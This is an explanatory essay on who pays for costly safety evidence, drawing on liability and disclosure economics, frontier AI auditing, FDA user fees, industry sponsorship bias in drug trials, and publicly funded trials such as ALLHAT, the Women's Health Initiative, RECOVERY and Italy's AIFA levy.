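# Who pays for costly safety evidence when the market does not reward it

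## Why companies produce too little safety evidence

Safety evidence consists of findings from tests, trials or monitoring that show how likely a product is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. It can come from a drug trial that counts heart attacks, a crash test or a search for software flaws. Some of this evidence is slow and expensive to produce, and the company best placed to produce it often has the least to gain from it.

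The problem now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. The companies that make them are called frontier developers. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It might find, for example, that a model gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus. An audit is a check by an outside body of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. It might find that a filter the company advertised was switched off for a tenth of its customers. Developers can and do evaluate their own models, but an audit requires a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests or audits a product and is neither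 its maker nor its buyer.

### Where the incentive goes missing

Safety evidence is often a public good: many can use it at once, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. If one developer develops and publishes a reliable test for whether a model will help an attacker break into a power station, every rival can run the test the next day. All of them get the same benefit, but only the first developer has paid for the work.

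*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that people use to compare AI models. In the paper's model, a benchmark's producer captures only a fraction of the value it creates, and it stops spending once another dollar would bring in less than a dollar for itself. If the fraction is a fifth, the producer stops when one more dollar would still create about five dollars of total benefit. The paper assumes that the fraction is below one and does not measure it, so the argument implies that producers spend too little but does not show by how much.

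Companies also have too little reason to produce safety evidence when the people who get hurt are not their customers. Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, whose *Liability for Accidents* (2005) contrasts the owner of a water heater that bursts with a driver whose car is hit by a company's truck. People will pay less for a risky water heater if they know about the risk, so the maker has some reason to reduce it. The driver bought nothing from the trucking company and can't put the same pressure on it. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an AI model is in the driver's position.

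Even when the victims are customers, the market rewards safety only if they can tell how risky each company's product is. Shavell shows that when they can, the market produces the right amount of care without help from the law. When they know only the average risk across all companies, a careful company cannot charge more than a careless one, so without liability no company spends anything on care. Safety evidence has the same problem, because a buyer who cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one will not pay extra for the thorough one. Brundage and colleagues expect this in AI, with responsible developers bearing higher costs while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply. They add that public reports seldom contain enough detail to show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

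The last reason is that a study can come out badly, and the results then lose the sponsor sales and may be used against it in a lawsuit. This is a worse problem than the other three because it gives a company a reason to avoid a study even if somebody else offers to pay.

### A study worth eight times its cost

Suppose a study of some hazard common to all frontier models costs $30 million (all figures here are invented). Each of five developers would gain $8 million from knowing the result, whoever runs the study, and the public would gain $200 million. The total benefit would be $240 million, so somebody ought to run the study.

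No developer will pay for the study alone, since it would spend $30 million to gain $8 million. Together the five would gain $40 million, and if they split the bill at $6 million each, each would come out $2 million ahead. But if one developer stays out while the other four go ahead, it still gains the full $8 million without paying anything. The four would then pay $7.5 million each and come out only $500,000 ahead. If a second developer leaves, the remaining three would have to pay $10 million each, which is more than they would gain, so the study would not go ahead. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold back in the hope that the other four will pay, and if two or more do this, the study does not happen.

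A compulsory charge of $6 million on each developer solves this problem because none can refuse to contribute. Each developer is $2 million better off than with no study, and the public receives its $200 million benefit without paying.

The five developers would readily accept the charge only because their own gains cover the cost of the study. If the study cost $50 million, it would still be worth far more than that to society, but it would cost the developers more than they gained as a group, so they would be right to refuse it in their own interest. Either the public would then have to pay for it, or the law would have to make the industry pay against its interest.

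### When liability is enough

Making companies pay for the harm they cause might remove the need for any charge. Shavell's work explains fairly exactly when that would be enough.

Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would cause. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so this sum is also its own expected cost and it chooses that level of care. Under negligence, a company pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the courts. If the courts set the standard at the best level for society, companies meet it because doing so costs less than paying damages.

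All this assumes that the company knows the risk. Often it does not, and has to decide whether to find out. Knowing the risk would let it spend more on precautions for a hazardous product and less for a safe one. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses the decision whether to find out. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's result that strict liability leads companies to acquire the socially right amount of information. The intuition is that a company that bears the whole harm and the whole cost of the study faces the same total cost as society does. Under negligence, the answer depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court asks only how careful the company was or also whether it should have looked into the risk.

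Suppose that the five developers in the invented example are strictly liable for harm, and that the public's $200 million consists entirely of avoided harm for which they would otherwise pay in equal shares. The study is then worth $48 million to each developer, the original $8 million plus $40 million in avoided liability. Any one of them would buy it for $30 million, though each would still prefer that another did. But this works only if the developers pay for at least 55 per cent of the harm. Below that, the study is worth less than $30 million to each developer, so none would buy it alone.

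A company can end up below that line in several ways. The best known is being unable to pay in full what it owes, which Shavell (1986) analyses in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company with $1 billion in assets that causes $20 billion of harm can pay for only a twentieth of it. If the five developers in the example expected to pay only a twentieth of the harm, the study would be worth $10 million to each of them and none would run it. Shavell (2005) finds that such parties engage in the dangerous activity too often and take too little care when they do. The problem is somewhat smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a company whose assets fall only a little short of the harm will still meet the standard of care to avoid paying at all. The article considers minimum-asset requirements and compulsory insurance as remedies.

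Liability also falls short when victims do not sue. In Shavell's survey, a victim sues only if the harm exceeds the cost of suing, so a company that causes ten million people to lose twenty dollars each may pay nothing. The incentive to gather safety information is clearest under strict liability, but courts reserve that rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, and negligence is the usual rule. A company that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes. It therefore produces too much of the risky product and has little reason to study the harm that remains after it has taken due care.

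Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that the availability of liability insurance can make a company prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is. A company that doesn't know can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may find that its risk is above average and have to pay more. In their model, a company that dislikes risk will therefore sometimes turn down a safety study even if the study is free. A good insurer may still push its customers to learn about their risks.

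### When the result may be bad

In the example, every developer gained from the study. Now suppose the study has a one-in-five chance of finding that the hazard is serious and hard to fix, and that publishing this result would cost each developer $22 million in lost sales and legal claims. Otherwise, each developer gains $8 million as before. On average, a published study is now worth $2 million to each developer (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 22), or $10 million to all five, but it costs $30 million. The $6 million charge that every developer should have welcomed before would now leave each of them $4 million worse off on average, so they can be expected to oppose it.

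If developers can instead withhold a bad result, and customers infer nothing from the silence, the study is worth $6.4 million to each developer and the same charge leaves each slightly ahead. The industry would then agree to fund the study, but only on the condition that it could withhold a bad result, which is the result the public most needs to see.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers think worse of a silent company, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never did a study, so silence hurts the company less than publishing a bad result would. When the law requires disclosure, companies can no longer hide bad results, which makes studies worth less to them,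 so fewer companies pay for one.

Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to gather more information, but the public sees only the favourable part, so compulsory disclosure makes better use of whatever information exists. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when one is better than the other. They do show that if demand for the product is linear, a company under compulsory disclosure gains exactly half of what society gains from the information, so it passes up any study that costs more than half of its social value. Their model assumes that all the harm falls on customers, whereas AI can also harm strangers. Where the harm falls on strangers, good news about safety should do less for sales, which gives companies even less reason to look for it.

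A duty to publish safety findings can discourage companies from looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this problem would disappear if a government could decide perfectly which studies companies must carry out, but that regulators rarely know enough to do so. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke.

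### Ways of paying

Governments and industries have a number of ways to pay for safety evidence:

- In an auditee-pays arrangement, the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner.
- A user fee is a charge on companies that pays for a regulator's work on their products, such as the review of a new drug.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry that pays for something of common benefit, like the $6 million charge in the example.
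- A pooled fund is money from several payers that a separate body holds, and with which that body chooses and pays the evaluators.
- A mandated study is one that a regulator orders a company to carry out at the company's own cost.
- A public trial is a study that government or another public funder pays for because no company will.
- A prize is a reward that the funder pays only once somebody has delivered a specified result or piece of evidence.

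Brundage and colleagues discuss levies, regulator-run pools and payment by insurers as alternatives to the field's current mixture of philanthropy and developers' own payments. They recommend none of these yet, because there is so little empirical evidence on how well they work.

Any arrangement for producing safety evidence has to settle who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who chooses the question, and who may publish the answer. The $6 million levy settles only who pays. If the five developers also choose the evaluator, they can pick a lenient one, and evaluators who want the next contract will know it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can become rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, and they blame this for failures in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even an independent evaluator is not much use if the developers set the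 question, since they can ask about the equivalent of the 150-pound rider. And if the developers control publication, they may withhold an honest answer to a good question. In the example, they would have agreed to pay only on the condition that they could do this.

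## Drug approval, where companies pay for both the trials and the review

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company pays for the trials that test whether the drug works and what harm it does. It also pays a user fee towards the FDA's review of the results, typically about a tenth of what the most important trials cost. Paying for the trials lets companies decide much of what researchers test and what doctors get to read. The user fees may also make the FDA too accommodating towards the industry it regulates.

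### From the laboratory to the market

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests and then trials in people. Phase 1 trials give it to a few dozen people, mainly to find out how the body handles it and what dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 trials give it to a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials are larger and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then sends the results in an application to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Phase 4 trials come after approval.

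*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data for 2000 to 2018 to estimate the average cost, in 2018 dollars, of all of a drug's trials at each stage of development.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Length in months | Chance of getting through | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31 | 68% | $11.8 million |
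| Phase 1 | 51 | 28 | 60% | $7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34 | 36% | $21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38 | 66% | $89.3 million |
| FDA review | – | 16 | 88% | $2.6 million |

Multiplying these chances gives 8.5 per cent, so about one in twelve drugs that enter the first stage reaches the market, and the successes have to pay for the failures. Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of an approved drug at $173 million, including phase 4 trials, and at $516 million once they added the drugs that failed. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return the company could have earned elsewhere on the same money, raised the figure to $879 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) used company accounts instead. Including failures and the cost of capital, it found a median of $708 million for drugs approved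 in 2019. The mean was higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

Only part of this money pays for pivotal trials, which provide the evidence on which the FDA mainly relies. A company runs them to show that the drug benefits the patients expected to take it. *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials* (Moore, Heyward and colleagues, 2020) priced all 225 pivotal trials behind 101 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017, using software that the industry uses to estimate costs. The median trial cost $19 million, and the median cost per drug was $48 million. These estimates are lower than the $89 million in the table partly because they leave out the company's own spending on design, oversight and the drug itself, and partly because the table gives means, which a few huge trials pull upwards. The most expensive trial in an earlier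 study, *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and Anderson, 2018), tested a heart-failure drug and cost about $347 million.

### Why companies pay for the trials

Companies pay because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. They have much less reason to wait for a rival to pay, because a company that proves its drug works gets permission to sell it and its rivals do not. Patents and periods of exclusivity, when the FDA may not approve a copy, then keep copies off the market for years. The company expects the profits from those years to repay the cost of the trials.

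Under the rule, a company also gains nothing by avoiding bad news before approval, because a drug without trials earns no money. But after approval, when the drug is already selling, a further study can only put those sales at risk unless it could also lead to new ones.

The FDA has considerable influence over the question that the trials must answer. Since 1962 the standard legal requirement has been at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, with exceptions that Congress has widened over time. For a new antidepressant, the FDA recommends three to five controlled trials, some against a placebo and some against the current standard treatment. Within such limits, the company designs the trials and chooses who runs them, often a contract research organisation, but it cannot choose a reviewer other than the FDA.

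### What the user fee pays for

Congress created the review fee in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when drug reviews were notoriously slow. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and half that for one without. It also lists a yearly programme fee of $416,857 for each approved product. Lachman Consultants' *Get Ready for PDUFA Program Fee Invoices for 2027* (2026) quotes an FDA letter that limits a company to five programme fees for any one application.

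The law requires 80 per cent of the fee revenue to come from programme fees, which companies pay on drugs already on sale, and 20 per cent from application fees, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register. The base revenue for the current year is about $1.5 billion before adjustments for inflation and other factors, as RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported in *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Fees may add to the money that Congress provides but may not replace it. RAPS reported in 2025 that user fees of all kinds, including those on generic drugs and medical devices, supply about half of the FDA's budget.

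The FDA's authority to charge the drug fee lasts five years at a time. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and performance goals, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The goals include deadlines for deciding on applications. Congress then has to pass the agreement into law.

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. On 14 August 2026 the FDA published the proposed terms for the next five years, and the public could comment until 16 October. The terms would let the agency extend its review deadline for an application once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Congress has not yet acted. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, RAPS reported.

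### Whether the fees make the FDA lenient

Critics of the fees object first that the FDA depends on them. In 2022 Congress was late in renewing the law, and FDA commissioner Robert Califf told staff that the drug programme's reserves would last only about five weeks into the new fiscal year. He warned that without reassurance from Congress the agency would have to start sending notices to employees whose jobs the fees paid for, according to RAPS. An agency in that position has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that help write each agreement. Criticism now also comes from inside the government. Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reports that a deputy FDA commissioner, Grace Graham, has joined health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in calling for reform to secure public trust. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, defends the fees as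 effective.

The deadlines that came with the fees may do more harm than the fees themselves. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed the data. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern around informal deadlines, such as the end of the month or year, in the United States and other countries. If time pressure does lead reviewers to make worse decisions, a regulator funded entirely by taxes would have the same problem once it promised to meet deadlines. The proposed one-time extension would address the time pressure without changing the fees.

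There are also signs that the FDA now requires less evidence. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, which covers approvals from 1995 to 2017, reports that at least two pivotal trials supported 81 per cent of approved uses at the start of the period and 53 per cent at the end. The share supported only by trials without a comparison group rose from 4 to 17 per cent. The fees are a weak explanation for this, because they were already in force in 1995 and much else changed afterwards. Congress had allowed more exceptions, and companies were developing more drugs for rare diseases, for which a second trial may be impossible. Some requirements, however, became tougher in practice. The share of approved uses with at least one trial lasting six months rose from 26 to 46 per cent.

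Defenders of the fees reply that slow reviews also harm patients. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says reviews averaged more than 29 months before the Act, while the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. Comparing an average with medians makes the improvement look a little larger than it was, but a fall of this size is hard to dismiss. The Chamber adds that about 70 per cent of new medicines used to reach patients abroad first, whereas about 70 per cent now win their first approval in the United States. More money and firm deadlines arrived together, so these figures cannot show which of them caused the changes.

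Defenders also argue that the FDA does not earn more by approving drugs. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Companies pay the yearly programme fee only for approved products, but the FDA first works out how much revenue the law allows it to raise and then sets the rates to produce that sum. One more approved drug mostly means that companies pay slightly less for each of the others.

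This rules out the idea that the FDA sells approvals one at a time, but it does not settle the worry about the negotiations every five years, in which the industry as a whole bargains over the agency's funding and goals. To test that worry, researchers would need to compare the FDA with a similar regulator that had the same deadlines but no fees.

### Whether the payer affects the result of a trial

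The evidence is much better on what happens when companies pay for the trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, pooled earlier comparisons of industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap, and sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment.

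The review found little evidence on whether sponsorship affects how studies report harms. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable findings about harm, and their results were consistent with sponsored studies doing so anywhere from 36 per cent less often to almost three times as often. Most of the literature on sponsorship is about whether drugs work, which matters less to a safety regulator than whether they cause harm.

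A gap of this kind could arise without bias if companies simply invest in better drugs. To account for this, Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing it with Prozac, another antidepressant. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

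Paroxetine, another antidepressant, is an example of how this measurement works. In trials that involved its maker, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, against 31 per cent on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, an advantage of 2 points. The effect of sponsorship for that comparison is the difference between the two, 14 points.

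Oostrom combined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in this way. In simplified form, the equation is *y* = *G* + *βS* + error, where *y* is how far a drug outperformed the placebo, or the least effective treatment if there was none. *G* is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, and *S* is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. The estimate of *β* is 0.17 standard deviations, against an average advantage of 0.35, so a drug looks 49 per cent more effective when its maker is involved. The size of this effect is uncertain, since giving more weight to larger trials reduces *β* to 0.10, and for antipsychotics alone the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

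Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Trials that involved a drug's maker were more likely to be published when the drug did well, while the result made little difference for other trials. Oostrom could find results for only 23 per cent of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one with visible results. If the missing trials resemble the 77 unpublished ones in the data, including them would cut the effect by about 90 per cent. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and a more cautious assumption about how many trials are missing gives about 50 per cent. The design features Oostrom could observe, such as dose, length and patients' age, explained about 4 per cent of the effect, with a wide margin of error.

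Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this behaviour when disclosure is voluntary, and the obvious remedy is to make trials harder to hide. Registration does this by putting a trial on a public list before the first patient joins, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to refuse unregistered trials. Oostrom's sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 after it. The effect was close to zero among registered trials, but these made up only 12 per cent of the sample.

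Registration probably does not explain all of the improvement. Expectations about openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. That law has been weakly enforced. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials complied and notes that nobody had ever been fined. Even so, the bias appears to have shrunk by about two-thirds while companies went on paying for trials much as before. Most of the problem was companies' control over publication, and reducing that control cost far less than finding someone else to pay for the trials would have.

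These figures do not measure bias in the FDA's own evidence. About 86 per cent of the treatment groups in Oostrom's data come from trials published after the drug was on sale, many of which served partly as marketing. Before approval, the maker runs nearly all the trials, so there are seldom other trials to compare them with. The FDA also receives trial reports directly, while doctors choosing between two approved drugs mostly have to rely on journals.

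### What the arrangement leaves unstudied

When companies pay for evidence in return for future sales, they produce little of it where they expect no extra sales, and old drugs are the clearest case. In Oostrom's data, makers sponsored about half of the treatment groups during the first two decades after a drug's approval and almost none after thirty years. By then other companies can usually sell copies, so a firm that proved an old drug useful for a new disease would share the reward with all of them. This evidence generally has to come from a publicly funded trial.

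Companies are also slow to test their drugs against the best alternative, although this is the comparison a doctor choosing between two approved drugs most wants. In the 2018 study by Moore, Zhang and Anderson, only 35 of the 138 pivotal trials compared the drug with another active drug. Those trials cost $48.9 million on average, compared with $28.8 million for trials against a placebo. The difference between two drugs that both work is small, so detecting it takes more patients. The company also risks showing that its drug is worse, and Oostrom found that sponsors tended to pick weaker competitors. Prescrire (2019), a French drug bulletin, argues that companies are unlikely to choose costlier and more informative trials voluntarily, and that regulators should require them.

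Trials also often exclude vulnerable groups, so when a drug goes on sale there is usually no information about its effects on them, according to NPS MedicineWise's *Evidence based medicine strengths and limitations*. Congress has tried to fill one of these gaps by offering companies extra exclusivity for studying drugs in children.

Drug trials often miss rare harms because they enrol too few patients. Three phase 3 trials of average size enrol about 1,900 patients in total. If a drug caused liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there would be about an 83 per cent chance of seeing no cases, even if all 1,900 patients took the drug and none took the placebo. A trial would need tens of thousands of patients to find such a harm reliably, and the company would be paying for a result that could only hurt its sales.

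Trials miss late harms because they end too soon. The problem is worst under accelerated approval, which lets a promising drug onto the market on early evidence. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers drugs that the FDA approved by this route from 2009 to 2018, mostly for cancer. The median pivotal trial lasted 10 months, and the median approval was based on 164 patients. With so few patients, a harm that affects one in a hundred has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing. The FDA can order further studies once such a drug is on sale, but by then the company has lost its strongest reason to finish them.

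## Drug trials paid for by the public and by levies

Governments have paid for some of the drug trials that companies have little reason to run. Three of the best known are ALLHAT and the Women's Health Initiative in the United States and RECOVERY in Britain. Each needed a government willing to fund it at the time. Italy and the United States have set up levies to give such research a steadier income.

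### A cheap blood-pressure drug against three newer ones

In the early 1990s, doctors could treat high blood pressure with an old, cheap diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove more salt and water, or with one of several newer, more expensive types of drug. They did not know which type prevented the most heart attacks, and no company had much to gain from finding out.

The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT). It took eight years and cost $102 million, according to *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention*. The trial enrolled 42,418 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. *Risk of hospitalized and non-hospitalized gastrointestinal bleeding in ALLHAT trial participants* reports that 15,255 people took the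 diuretic chlorthalidone and about 9,050 took each of the newer drugs, amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

The investigators stopped the doxazosin part early because patients taking it were having more cardiovascular problems than those on the diuretic. In each of the other three groups, between 11.3% and 11.5% of patients had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease within six years, a difference that could be due to chance. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension* also reports that patients on amlodipine had more heart failure than those on the diuretic, and that patients on lisinopril had more heart failure and more strokes. The newer drugs therefore did no better than the cheap diuretic on the main outcome, and did worse on some others.

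The trial cost about $2,400 per participant. It enrolled 67 times as many patients as a typical phase 3 trial, but its total cost was only slightly above Sertkaya and colleagues' average for one drug's phase 3 trials, before adjusting for inflation.

*Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality* reports that the results came out in December 2002 to wide press coverage and formed a major part of the next national treatment guidelines. But *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention*, which tested a programme to get doctors to prescribe more of the cheap drugs, described the results' effect on everyday prescribing as "insubstantial".

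After a company-paid approval trial, the FDA can refuse to let the drug onto the market. ALLHAT had no comparable consequence for the newer drugs. Their makers could go on selling and promoting them, and nobody stood to make much money by promoting a cheap diuretic. A public funder that wants a trial like this to change what doctors do probably also has to pay to promote the result, or persuade insurers to act on it.

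### Hormones after the menopause

For years American doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause to relieve symptoms and to prevent osteoporosis and heart disease, according to *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers*. The maker had little reason to test whether the drugs prevented these diseases.

The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, tested hormone therapy in the Women's Health Initiative. Between 1993 and 1998, investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Another 10,739 women, who had had a hysterectomy, received oestrogen alone or a placebo. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that both trials ended early. The first stopped after 5.6 years because the combination raised the risk of breast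 cancer, and the second after 6.8 years because oestrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart. Companies' own trials had not shown this, although the hormones had been widely used for years.

Hormone use fell sharply after the first result, so this trial changed what doctors did. The financial value of that change depends mainly on how many women would otherwise have kept taking the drugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that hormones cause one extra serious illness a year for every 1,000 women who take them, that each illness costs $50,000 to treat, and that two million women stop. The saving is $100 million a year. If half of those women would have stopped anyway, only $50 million of that is due to the trial. The estimate also has to subtract what the women lost by stopping, such as relief from symptoms and protection against fractures, and put a price on years of healthy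 life. When millions of people take a drug, a small risk to each can easily cause harm that costs more than a trial, but nobody can observe how many women would have taken hormones without this one.

The size of the risk is also disputed for some women. Most participants started hormones long after the menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already high. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, reports that later analyses suggested a different balance of risks for women who start sooner. An older group suited a trial about preventing chronic disease, but was less suitable for advising a woman of 50 with hot flushes. If such women gave up a treatment that would have helped them, the trial's benefit was smaller than the average risks imply. Public funders can also choose a question that does not quite match the decision people later use the answer to make.

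### RECOVERY and the cost of each patient

ALLHAT took eight years. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that Britain's RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 began recruiting nine days after the investigators submitted its protocol. The University of Oxford ran the trial, and a publicly funded research network supported it in 177 hospital organisations.

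RECOVERY's design was partly based on ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments in the 1980s. According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, the organisers of ISIS-2 persuaded busy hospitals to take part by keeping the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum. In RECOVERY, almost anyone in hospital with proven or suspected COVID-19 could join if the doctor thought the treatments suitable. Staff filled in a short online form, and the patient was randomly allocated a treatment. Staff filled in a second short form when the patient died, went home or had been in the trial for 28 days. The investigators took much of the remaining information from national health records, as *Clinical trial results in context* explains.

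Each of these choices reduced the cost of adding a patient. Hospitals did not need a separate research team to run long assessments, and the investigators did not have to collect data the health service had already recorded. Several treatments also shared one comparison group of patients receiving usual care, so testing another drug did not require another trial. More than 38,000 people took part in England alone.

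The simple design limits what the trial can show. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug, which could bias judgements of how ill someone feels, although it can hardly bias a count of deaths. Short forms also leave little room for recording unexpected side effects, so a trial like this is better at showing whether a drug saves lives than at finding every harm it causes.

RECOVERY soon showed that neither hydroxychloroquine, which doctors and politicians had promoted widely, nor the HIV treatment lopinavir-ritonavir helped patients in hospital. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been on sale for decades, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists the ten treatments for which the investigators had published results by 2024. The results also supported the FDA's approval of tocilizumab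 for some COVID-19 patients, according to *Advice to the FDA to Improve Its Proposed Guidelines*. The maker of this patented drug therefore gained a new approved use partly from evidence that the British public had paid for.

Doctors learned much less from many other COVID-19 trials. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century*, a joint statement by four heart associations, says these trials had stricter entry rules and collected more data on each patient. They often measured outcomes such as time to improvement rather than death, and were too small to give clear answers. Many of the small trials found benefits from treatments that did not reduce deaths in the larger ones.

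Even RECOVERY may have recruited too slowly. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* models what would have happened if every National Health Service hospital had assigned two research nurses to the trial, raising the recruitment rate from 15 to 50 per cent. The answer on dexamethasone would have come sooner, at a cost of about £10,700 for each extra year of healthy life, below the study's £20,000 threshold for good value. The sum is modest for a government, but officials would have to spend it while the trial was still recruiting.

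### Italy's charge on drug promotion

A funder that has to ask for money for each trial may not get it in time, or may lose it when a new government takes over. Italy tried to avoid this by giving its medicines agency, AIFA, a dedicated source of income. Under Article 48 of the Ministero della Salute's *Legge 326 del 2003* (2003), every drug company operating in Italy pays 5 per cent of what it spent on promotion in the previous year. Since 2022 a second law has added 2 per cent for work on rare diseases.

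Companies report their own spending and are allowed to leave out the cost of promotional staff, so the levy misses much of what they spend on sales representatives. A company can also pay less by moving money from advertising to staff. In 2025 the 5 per cent charge raised €33.9 million and the 2 per cent charge €13.6 million, according to AIFA's *Bilancio di esercizio e nota integrativa al 31/12/2025* (2026). The revenue from the 5 per cent charge implies about €678 million of declared promotional spending.

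Little of the money goes to independent trials. The law reserves half of the 5 per cent charge for a fund that buys drugs for patients with rare or serious diseases. This may be a good use, but it produces no evidence. AIFA's board divides the other half among several purposes, and the accounts show how it allocated the 2025 income.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying drugs for patients with rare or serious diseases | €17.0 million |
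| Rare-disease studies, registries and screening tests (the 2 per cent charge) | €13.6 million |
| Other agency activities, including staff training | €9.0 million |
| Independent research on drugs | €5.0 million |
| Monitoring the safety of drugs in use | €2.0 million |
| Independent information about drugs | €1.0 million |

The arrangement keeps companies away from the research their levies fund. AIFA chooses the broad topics, and researchers at hospitals, universities and other non-profit bodies propose the trials. In its second call for proposals in 2025, AIFA (2025) excluded any institution with a financial interest in the company that sells the drug under test. Companies may help pay for the experimental drugs but not for the rest of the trial. The early research contracts also required researchers to publish their results.

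The best evidence on what the levy produced is *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016), which followed up the rare-disease projects that AIFA approved from 2005 to 2007. The agency approved 64 projects for €13.7 million, or about €214,000 each, and 62 of them started. By November 2015 researchers had published results from 39. That compares well with a group of trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, of which 59 per cent reached full publication in a somewhat longer period.

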